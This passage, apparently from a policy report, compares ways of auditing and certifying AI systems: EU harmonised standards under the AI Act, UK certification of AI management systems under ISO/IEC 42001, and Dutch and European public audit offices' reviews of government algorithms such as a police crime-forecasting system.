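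The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

The new duties won't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a type and model if the provider lawfully sold one before that date. A company that sells its first hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the agency could use a non-compliant eligibility tool for more than two and a half years after the duties start. Most AI developers change their products often, and regulators will need good version records to decide which changes are significant.

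### Who should decide

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees these standards. The group objects that private committees dominated by large technology companies are writing rules that affect fundamental rights, and that the public can't find out who the members work for. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The committee's code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

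The two sides disagree even about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of its 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire that one of JTC 21's own groups launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

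Both counts could be roughly right. A self-employed consultant might be listed as independent in the questionnaire but as a consultancy in the campaigners' count. The people who answer a questionnaire about diversity may also not be typical of the committee. A public list of members and their employers would probably explain most of the difference.

The number of participants is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay several employees to attend meetings for years. The EU funds some of the other participants. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, and the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations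 that can comment on drafts, including Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

Cost is another complaint. National standards bodies and their distributors sell European standards, and even the draft of EN 18286 was for sale, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026) shows. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards (those the Commission requests to support EU law) because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. Someone who wants to object to a draft before it has legal force may still have to pay for it, or find a standards body that lets people read it during the enquiry.

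The Commission has three main replies to the critics. First, it reviews every standard before citing it, and national governments or the European Parliament can object afterwards. Second, following a standard is voluntary. Third, translating the law into technical specifications takes expertise found largely in industry.

The review does seem to be more than a formality. The Commission decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it treats "risk" differently from the Act. But the Commission also says it can't interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal aims. This division of labour works well for a pull test on a toy but badly for a limit on wrong refusals, because that limit is both a technical specification and a decision about who should bear the consequences of errors.

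The second reply is legally correct but weaker in practice. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. A small company that doesn't use them has to prove that its own method is good enough, and if it provides biometric systems, it also has to pay a notified body.

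The argument from expertise is fairly persuasive for questions such as how to sample test cases or keep logs, because engineers who have run such systems are likely to answer them better than officials. But knowing how to measure wrong refusals doesn't give engineers special authority to decide how many the public should accept. Claimants and elected politicians have at least as much right to decide that.

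JTC 21 may not set a threshold either. If the committee can't agree on one, it can tell providers to choose a suitable threshold and record their reasons. Each company's choice would then sit in technical files that the public normally can't read. That seems worse than a number in a published standard, which anyone could at least criticise.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025). It still saw room for improvement, and in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, it asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent.

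Article 41 also lets the Commission bypass the committees by writing "common specifications" itself. These give providers the same presumption of compliance as a cited standard. Officials would then be answerable for any threshold they set, though they would need much of the same technical advice. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

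## United Kingdom: certifying organisations and accrediting auditors

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, and its governments have mostly treated AI assurance, the checking of AI, as an industry to build. Under this approach, companies would buy assurance because customers, insurers or investors ask for it, and the government would help make it worth buying. The best-developed certificate in this market covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company can be certified even if one of its systems works badly.

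### The market and its size

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) promised a roadmap for AI assurance within three months and a pilot of an AI Standards Hub within six. The hub helps companies, researchers and campaign groups find AI standards and take part in writing them. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement science, is a founding partner. According to the AI Standards Hub's *The UK's National AI Strategy*, standards help assurance by making its subject "more objectively measurable", so that an assessor can report whether a system meets a standard.

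Four years later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out how to support independent assessors. The government counted 524 companies with about 12,500 employees in the British market for AI assurance. It valued the market at £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) in 2024, and thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell.

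That forecast implies growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a director of the trade association techUK spoke of only a six-fold increase over the next decade. Even the industry's current size is uncertain, because the roadmap also cites an earlier estimate of 161 British assurance firms. The count presumably depends on whether it includes large consultancies with small AI teams.

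The government admitted that the quality of what these firms sell was unclear. It cited a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assessors also struggled to get data and documents from the companies they assessed, much as auditors in New York did.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

The roadmap compares three ways to improve quality. Certification of AI products was outside its scope.

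| Option | What someone would check | The government's main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and qualifications | It needs a supply of good training, and the profession's boundaries are unclear |
| Process certification | A method that an assurance firm uses, such as a bias audit | It is slow and costly, and good practice is still changing |
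| Accreditation | An assurance firm's competence and impartiality | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

The government chose to start with individual practitioners, because firms could then show clients that they employ competent staff, and because BCS, the professional body for IT, was already calling for a register. A regulated profession seemed premature, so the first steps would be a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the field.

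On process certification, the government pointed to cybersecurity, where approval under an international scheme called the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. It also worried that certifying a method would suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Accreditation looked more promising for certifiers of management systems, but the government thought the market was too immature to benefit fully.

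Training should reduce careless work like New York City's review of published bias audits, but it can't make up for vague criteria. If two qualified auditors disagreed, a professional register would not help a client decide which was right.

### What existed by December 2026

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial one-year term. BCS leads the consortium. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's tasks for that year include the code of ethics, a registration process, the skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that work on the code, framework and map was still under way in September.

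Researchers have some influence on this work. The Alan Turing Institute studied auditors' skills for the government and found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because practical courses are scarce and expensive. The consortium's core members include the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Lara Groves, who led the interviews with New York's auditors, is a senior researcher there. The other core members are mainly standards and professional bodies. A separate group run by techUK advises on behalf of industry.

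The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government instead announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which called the centre a cornerstone of the fund. The centre received £10.5 million (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). If that came out of the £11 million, about £500,000 is left for other recipients. In September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise when it opened for applications.

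According to DSIT's procurement notice *Centre for AI Measurement*, the centre's programme includes new testing tools and research on performance measures for highly capable AI. This work may be the most useful part of the policy, because assessors can't verify a property without a way to measure it.

Accreditation has moved faster than the government expected. In November 2025, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited its first certifier of AI management systems, the standards company BSI (BSI, 2025). Others, including LRQA and ISOQAR, have followed, and UKAS has finished its pilot and opened the scheme to regular applications. In August 2026 it also accredited PECB to certify individual auditors of these systems (PECB, 2026). A year earlier, no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued a certificate of competence in AI assurance. But PECB's scheme came before the consortium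 had agreed on the skills an auditor needs.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the chain above it

The certificates are based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, controls and reviews with which an organisation governs its AI. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any AI system. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must write a "statement of applicability" that explains which ones it uses and why it has left out the others.

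ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds requirements for AI expertise and stricter conflict-of-interest rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for bodies that certify any kind of management system. Each auditor needs 24 hours of training and at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection. They also need at least one year of work experience related to AI, which may count toward the four. One year is not much for judging a complicated system, though the team as a whole must understand the kind of AI the client uses. Until 2027, team leaders may qualify with experience of information security audits instead of AI audits.

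The resulting chain has three links:

| Who checks | What they check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| UKAS | The certifier, such as BSI | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| The certifier | The company's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The company | Its own AI systems | Its own procedures and targets |

UKAS reviews certifiers' paperwork and also observes their auditors at work. During the pilot, it did this in the UK, the United States, China and India. However, only the company seeking certification has to test any AI.

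### A certification audit from start to renewal

If the company that makes the benefits agency's sorting system wants a certificate, international rules apply. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, covers them clause by clause.

The company first proposes a scope, such as the development and support of the sorting system. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks, and that the statement of applicability reflects the scope. The company must also disclose whether a consultant helped set up its management system. If the company wants to withhold source code or raw data, the certifier decides whether a proper audit is possible without them, and can't go ahead if it isn't.

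In stage 1, the auditors read the company's AI policy, risk assessment and procedures. They write a report on how the management system is designed and whether the company is ready for stage 2.

In stage 2, auditors check whether staff follow the procedures by interviewing them, watching them work and sampling records. Suppose the company requires a test before every change to the model, made 200 changes last year, and skipped the test for ten of them. An auditor who picks ten change records at random has a 59% chance of finding no skipped tests, and would need about 40 records for a 90% chance of finding at least one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" without giving a number, so two competent auditors could easily reach different findings about this company. The audit report must at least include a warning that it is based on a sample.

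An auditor who finds a skipped test records a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. The company has to work out the cause and the remedy itself, because the auditor may not suggest either. Before issuing the certificate, the certifier needs only an acceptable plan for fixing a minor nonconformity, but it must verify that the company has fixed a major one. If it can't verify this within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. A nonconformity is broadly major if it puts the management system's results in doubt, and whether ten skipped tests do so is partly a matter of judgement.

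Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate gives the scope, an expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability. It must also state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified.

The certifier returns at least once in each calendar year between full audits, and the first visit must come within 12 months of the certification decision. These surveillance visits cover only part of the management system, including complaints, recent changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year, a renewal audit covers the whole system. Between visits, the company must tell the certifier about major changes to its management system, and the certifier can investigate complaints at short notice. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails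 to meet the requirements, or refuses the visits.

A company that updates its model every month could release a dozen versions between two of a certifier's visits. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a summary of a techUK paper, calls for moving from point-in-time assessments to continuous monitoring. A certifier could monitor some records fairly cheaply, for example by having the company send it an automatic notice whenever a new version goes live without a test report.

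### A certified company with a bad system

Suppose the company's target is to route 90% of applications correctly. It tests every version, a manager signs each result, and a committee reviews complaints every quarter. The latest version routes 92% of all applications correctly but only 80% of handwritten ones, so one in five handwritten applications goes to the wrong team. The auditors find the test reports, signatures and minutes, see that the company has met its overall target, and recommend a certificate.

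The audit does take some account of results. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors must determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its management system, and they need the skill to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the system that failed. A good auditor might notice many complaints from people who write by hand, or ask why the risk assessment doesn't mention them. But the company chooses its own targets, as providers do under the EU's new quality management standard. If the company has considered handwriting and recorded a reason for accepting the errors, the auditor has little basis to object.

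The certifier assesses how an organisation manages AI, perhaps in only one division, but readers can easily mistake the certificate for a judgement on the AI itself. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), for example, told manufacturers that they could now get assurance "that their AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". A buyer should therefore read the scope on the certificate and ask the supplier for the statement of applicability.

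Defenders of this approach can reply that processes last longer than test results. A score for version 3 may not hold for version 4, but a rule that the company must test every version still applies. Researchers are still working out how to measure many properties of AI, but auditors can already check who is responsible for a risk, whether the company keeps logs, and whether complaints lead to changes. Later audits of performance will also need those logs and version records.

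This is a good reason to want the certificate from a supplier that will update a system for years, but the certificate is much less helpful to an agency that must decide this month whether the current version can read handwriting. The agency could ask for the certificate and also write an accuracy requirement for handwritten forms into the contract. Buckley notes that most operators of critical infrastructure buy their AI, which makes the purchase a good time for such checks. Some assurance firms do test systems directly. BSI, for example, sells a service that examines algorithms, models and datasets.

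People may also stop following a process after the auditor leaves, a problem that Chinese police inspectors reported too. Stage 2 should catch some of these lapses, which makes it considerably better than a review of documents alone.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether certified companies have better AI systems, because audit reports are normally confidential. They can ask a certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but not how many nonconformities the auditors found. Researchers can more easily check New York's published audits.

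### Who pays the auditor

The company chooses its certifier and pays the fees. A certifier that often refuses certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, and one that also sells advice may end up judging its own work.

The rules for certifiers are much clearer than New York's on whether an auditor may also advise a client. A certifier may not sell its clients advice on their management systems or carry out their internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban to advice on AI, information security, data protection and risk management, and forbids certifiers to avoid the ban by calling an internal audit an "inspection" or "assessment". Auditors may still point out what could be improved, as long as they don't recommend a specific solution. For example, they could tell the sorting company that its test reports don't separate handwritten forms, but they couldn't tell it which scanner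 to buy.

Several rules deal with less direct conflicts:

- Someone who has advised a company on its management system should wait two years before auditing it.
- A certifier should wait two years if a consultancy it has ties with advised the company.
- A certifier can't subcontract its AI management audits to another organisation.
- It can't suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

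The certifier must also examine whether its own finances could put pressure on its impartiality, and consult people with different interests in its work, such as clients, consumers and regulators.

Under accreditation, an outside body, UKAS, checks all this. It can look at the certifier's staff records and contracts, observe its audits, and withdraw its accreditation if the certifier breaks the rules. This is an improvement on New York, where nobody accredits the auditors. But certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look the certifier up in UKAS's public directory.

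None of these rules changes who pays the auditor. They are better at preventing auditors from selling advice than at preventing them from being slightly too lenient about which failures count as major. A regulator or a large buyer could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning the certifier and having the company pay a fixed fee. This would probably make audits slower to arrange, and it would partly conflict with a policy of growing a competitive market.

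### The Manchester Compact

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so, and objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Voluntary certification doesn't change that, because developers can decline it.

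On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

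The proposal is mainly about frontier AI, where a few outside auditors already examine developers by agreement. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, but he didn't announce that they would be required to accept the evaluations.

Auditors can't yet assess developers against the guardrail on independent checks because it doesn't define who counts as independent, what evidence a developer must show or what "managing" a risk means. A developer could arguably satisfy it with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since an accredited certifier is independent and checks how a company manages risk. But that audit wouldn't have to test whether the developer's latest model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. New international standards could require such tests, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of them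 before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

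## The Netherlands and other states: public audit offices examine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is a supreme audit institution, an independent state body that examines how a government spends money and carries out its policies. Most countries have one. The Court chooses what to examine, and ministers must by law give it the information it needs. It doesn't rely on vendors for data, as New York's bias auditors do, or on clients for fees, as UK certifiers do. It publishes its findings and sends them to parliament. It isn't a court of law, so it can't fine an agency or order it to switch a system off.

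The Court began examining algorithms through its regular audit work. Its vice-president, Irrgang (2021), explained at the conference *Better Algorithms for better policies* that it audits the ministries' annual reports every year to assess how ministers account for spending, management and results. Auditors have to examine the software that awards housing benefit to check whether the state paid it correctly.

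### Deriving criteria from older rules

Dutch agencies had misused algorithms before the government had a list of basic requirements for them. In February 2020 a court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a fraud detection system, infringed privacy rights. The tax authority's benefits department stopped using a risk model that July, and the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote a list of requirements in consultation with many government organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021).

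For most of its questions the Court could draw on rules that agencies already had to follow. These are four examples.

| Existing rule | What the auditors ask |
|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Has the agency assessed the privacy risks in writing, where the law requires it? |
| ISO/IEC 27002 and the Dutch government's security baseline | Does the agency change access rights as soon as an employee leaves or changes jobs? |
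| General principles of good administration | Is the algorithm's logic clear enough to the people it affects? |
| Constitutional and human rights law | Do the data or the model discriminate? |

The framework is most precise on questions taken from older fields. The question about access rights is close to an auditable criterion, because two auditors who compare a list of former staff with a list of active accounts should get the same answer. The question about discrimination is much harder to audit because the framework doesn't specify a measure or a limit. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two of the Court's staff, write that there is still no standard way to deal with bias or choose a model.

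The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework for auditing algorithms has eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and its data and 15 on privacy, followed by a set on IT management. The Court linked many of these questions to ethical principles such as fairness and respect for human autonomy, rather than writing a separate set on ethics.

### Nine algorithms, three passes

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit looked for algorithms in current use that greatly affected people or businesses and that agencies seemed most likely to be using badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology. Because the Court selected for risk, its results can't be extrapolated to the whole government.

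| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong | Met the requirements |
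| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for Covid support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Awards housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several counts |
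| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts |

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit), describes how the auditors reached these verdicts. For each risk in the framework, an agency had to explain how it limited the risk and provide supporting documents. At least two auditors assessed the material, asked the agency for comments and then assessed it again. The whole team also compared the nine cases for consistency.

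The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk by default, but the auditors could lower the risk rating if the context or another safeguard justified it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the key elements (the report's summary chart shows 12). This rule is fairly clear, although lowering a risk rating takes judgement. The chart also uses one symbol for both medium and high risk, so readers can't tell which agencies came close to passing.

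Many of the failures had little to do with AI. Six of the nine organisations did not know whether only authorised staff could see the data or change the algorithm, and the Court had been finding similar IT problems across government for years. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. None of the nine was both technically complex and able to take decisions without an official.

A pass didn't mean that an algorithm was accurate. The auditors saw the models and could explain broadly how most of them worked, but they judged the controls from documents and from what they heard and observed in interviews. This method can miss problems, as it did with the Covid support scheme, whose algorithm approved low-risk applications automatically and sent the others to an official. The Enterprise Agency used its experience to improve the algorithm but never analysed how its awards differed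 from what businesses had applied for. The Court concluded that nobody could tell whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications. According to the ministry's later reply, the Court still rated the agency's controls on data and the model as fully effective.

### A passport photo checker that its owner couldn't check

The National Office for Identity Data uses an algorithm to help officials decide whether a passport photo meets international standards. The algorithm checks whether the head is centred and the right size, and whether the eyes are level. The official can overrule its advice.

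The office had outsourced the algorithm's development and maintenance under a contract with no clear terms about how the algorithm should work. As a result, the office couldn't check whether it still worked properly and didn't know which variables it used. The office hadn't assessed the privacy risks either. The Court warned that such an algorithm might reject photos of people of a particular nationality more often, but it did not test whether this one did. The Court's legal right to evidence was little help, because the office couldn't hand over information it had never obtained from its supplier.

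The office fixed much of this immediately. It assessed the privacy risks, set requirements for the supplier and established that the supplier may not change the algorithm without the office's knowledge, according to the interior ministry's reply to the audit, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). The office also said it had received no complaints. That is weak evidence of fairness, since someone whose photo is rejected will probably have another one taken rather than complain. A better check would be to run the algorithm on several thousand acceptable photos of people from different groups and compare the rejection rates, much as NIST does with face recognition.

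### A police forecast that nobody had checked for bias

The police's Crime Anticipation System calculated once a week where and when certain crimes were likely. Local teams used the forecasts to plan their work. In late 2022, 160 teams used them for home burglary and 71 for youth nuisance.

The Court found that the police did not check the system for bias, had not assessed its privacy risks and had collected more data than they needed. Until recently, for example, they received figures on the percentage of "non-Western" immigrants in an area but did not use them in the calculations.

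The main worry about bias was that the system learned from past crime records. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts a month and residents report half of them. If officers patrol only the first neighbourhood and discover 20 of the unreported thefts there, the records will show 70 thefts in the first and 50 in the second. A system that uses these records will send still more patrols to the first neighbourhood.

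The police had tried to prevent this by relying mainly on residents' reports rather than on what officers discovered themselves. In the example, the system would then correctly treat the two neighbourhoods as equal. But if residents of one neighbourhood trust the police less and report only 30 thefts, the forecast will be wrong again. In *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), a set of written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the justice minister conceded that residents' reports might contain such a bias.

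The minister also objected that the Court had used the wrong law. The GDPR doesn't apply to this kind of police work, which falls under a separate Police Data Act with its own conditions for a privacy assessment. This is a good objection to the finding about the missing assessment, and it shows a danger in deriving audit criteria from other rules. But it doesn't address the finding about bias checks, which an agency needs under either law to know whether its forecasts are fair.

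The minister's earlier answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), noted that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures as fully effective. She wrote that most of the others existed but that the police had not documented them well enough. An auditor can't give much credit for an undocumented check, but poor records are a less serious failing than the published chart suggests. The Court could have avoided some of the dispute by publishing its full assessment of each algorithm.

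### What the agencies did afterwards

All six algorithms that failed the audit stayed in use. The state secretary for digitalisation asked IT and privacy officers at the agencies and their ministries whether continued use was responsible, and concluded from their replies that it was. Her conclusion therefore relied on the agencies' and ministries' own assessment of an independent auditor's findings. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit welcomed her intervention but called the replies from the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

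There were sensible reasons to keep some algorithms running. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), the Enterprise Agency had handled 722,000 applications and advances under the Covid scheme and would have needed more than 400 extra full-time staff in the busiest weeks to work as fast by hand. The Court also warned that abandoning an algorithm can mean more manual work and fewer alerts about misuse.

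The police started work on an impact assessment and set up a project with the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to develop methods for detecting bias. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* records that they began phasing out the forecasting system on 1 December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations. The newspaper NRC reported that they had done so quietly, which led to more questions in parliament. The decision came three and a half years after the audit, so the audit was probably one influence among several.

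Progress elsewhere was uneven. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that audited organisations have greatly improved their privacy records, though one had a small team and more than 50 privacy assessments to finish. In October 2022 the government promised a public register of algorithms. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5% of the government's AI systems were in the register. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that the survey counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested, and that agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half.

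The Court has audited algorithms every year since 2022. In its audits of the ministries' 2025 annual reports, it examined another police algorithm, iTrechter, and called for improvements to an algorithm Customs uses for export checks, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*.

### A joint European guide and an American framework

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a more technical guide, "Auditing machine learning algorithms", in November 2020 and updated it in 2023. According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, the guide was the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject and draws on scientific findings and the offices' own pilot audits. It lists risks and suggested tests, and includes a spreadsheet that guides auditors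 through them. Readers need some knowledge of quantitative methods but not expertise in machine learning.

The guide covers only systems that learn from data, while the Dutch framework also applies to simple decision rules. That made the guide less useful at first, because auditors rarely came across systems that learn from data. The UK's National Audit Office wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many examples of machine learning in public decisions. Norway's audit office, the Riksrevisjonen, has since combined the two approaches in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*.

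The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* in June 2021. It had first held a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives questions and audit procedures for each recommended practice. It doesn't impose duties on agencies, whose obligations to monitor AI come from other federal policies.

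All three documents deal with whether a system still works after its launch, but they lead an auditor to different evidence.

| Document | What the auditor asks for | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch framework | Proof that the agency regularly monitors the algorithm's availability, quality and compliance with current law | No effective monitoring, which makes the remaining risk high unless something else reduces it |
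| Joint guide | Data and results that let the auditor compare performance in testing and in real use | Clearly worse results in real use that the agency hasn't noticed or can't explain |
| GAO framework | The range of drift that the agency considers acceptable, and evidence that it checks for drift | No defined range, or no response when the system drifts outside it |

In the benefits agency example, the sorting system becomes less accurate as handwritten applications become more common. The agency could satisfy the Dutch framework's question with monthly monitoring reports. An auditor following the joint guide would find that the model's accuracy, 95% in testing, is only 92% in use. GAO's auditors would ask what share of handwritten forms the agency is prepared to accept. If the agency had set a limit of 30% and the share had reached a third, the auditors could report a breach.

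GAO's criterion is probably the easiest of the three to audit, but the audited agency chooses the range, just as companies choose their own targets under ISO/IEC 42001. The joint guide gives the best information about the system itself, and applying it takes the most skill and the best data. Only the Dutch framework has a rule for turning the answers into an overall verdict.

### The 2026 parallel audit

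In March 2026, the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI) published *Parallel Audit on AI*, which reports on the largest joint exercise so far. It brings together findings from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's audit office coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025.

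The offices voted on nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, staff, and language technology. They divided these into more than 92 questions, some with yes-or-no or numerical answers and others open-ended. They grouped the open-ended answers under common terms to compare them.

Every country reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside cloud providers. All had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Many reported that AI had raised productivity, but governments did not consistently monitor or evaluate their projects, and they often measured efficiency without looking at service quality or risk. EUROSAI concluded that governments often commit to ethical principles without "consistent, testable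 assurance".

These findings cover how well governments have prepared for AI and give little evidence of whether any particular system works. A country could answer yes when asked whether it has an oversight body even if that body had never examined an algorithm. EUROSAI also acknowledges that the offices had different mandates, used different definitions and could not all answer every question. Parts of the audit covered mainly central government, and the figures on computing infrastructure were hard to compare. An appendix has separate national reports from only six of the 12 countries, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the findings for the other six.

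### What a legal right to evidence can achieve

An agency can't end a public audit by replacing the auditor, and it can't keep an embarrassing result private. Both are common problems when companies hire their own auditors. Reporting to parliament can bring out information that the auditors didn't publish. After the 2022 audit, members of the Dutch lower house asked what data the police system used, how it affected young people and how many teams relied on it, and ministers had to answer. But parliament has a lot to read, since the Court sent it 59 publications in 2022 alone.

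The power to compel evidence is mostly limited to the public sector. The Court can examine ministries and independent organisations with public tasks, such as the Social Insurance Bank, but it has no general right to audit a bank's credit scoring or an employer's hiring tool. Governments also buy more and more of their technology, and the passport photo case shows that a supplier can leave both the agency and the Court without evidence. The Court recommends that agencies agree on goals, risks and monitoring when they buy an algorithm. A contract clause giving public auditors access to the supplier's records would also help.

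Public audits are also slow and infrequent. In February 2025 the state secretary told parliament that the Court was examining three algorithms that year, as it had in previous years (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The Court's 2024 survey found 120 AI systems in regular use. At three a year, the Court would need 40 years to audit each of them once, and agencies will have replaced most of them long before then. The Court can at least choose the riskiest ones, and an agency that expects an audit may keep better records.

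Other public inspectors can cover some of the gap and may look more closely at results. In early 2026 the justice inspectorate reported on algorithms that the probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year to help estimate whether someone will reoffend. DutchNews (2026) wrote that the system was wrong 20% of the time and that one of its algorithms did not meet government standards. Judges use reports based on these estimates to decide on sentences and early release, so an error rate is probably more useful to them than a finding about missing documents.

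The Court can't make agencies accept the criteria it chooses. The Social Insurance Bank argued that the framework was mainly for self-learning systems, while its own pension algorithm followed simple rules and had other safeguards. The benefits department replied that its general IT controls already protected the housing benefit algorithm. The Court answered that its requirements came from existing laws and standards, and that algorithms need specific protection against changes and manipulation.

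The EU's AI Act will eventually give auditors binding criteria for high-risk systems, and van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen expect the Court to take them into account. But the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably exclude the housing benefit algorithm. That algorithm is part of a system that calculates €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households. The Court will still need criteria from data protection, security and administrative law to audit rule-based software of this kind.

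## United States: monitoring AI systems after deployment

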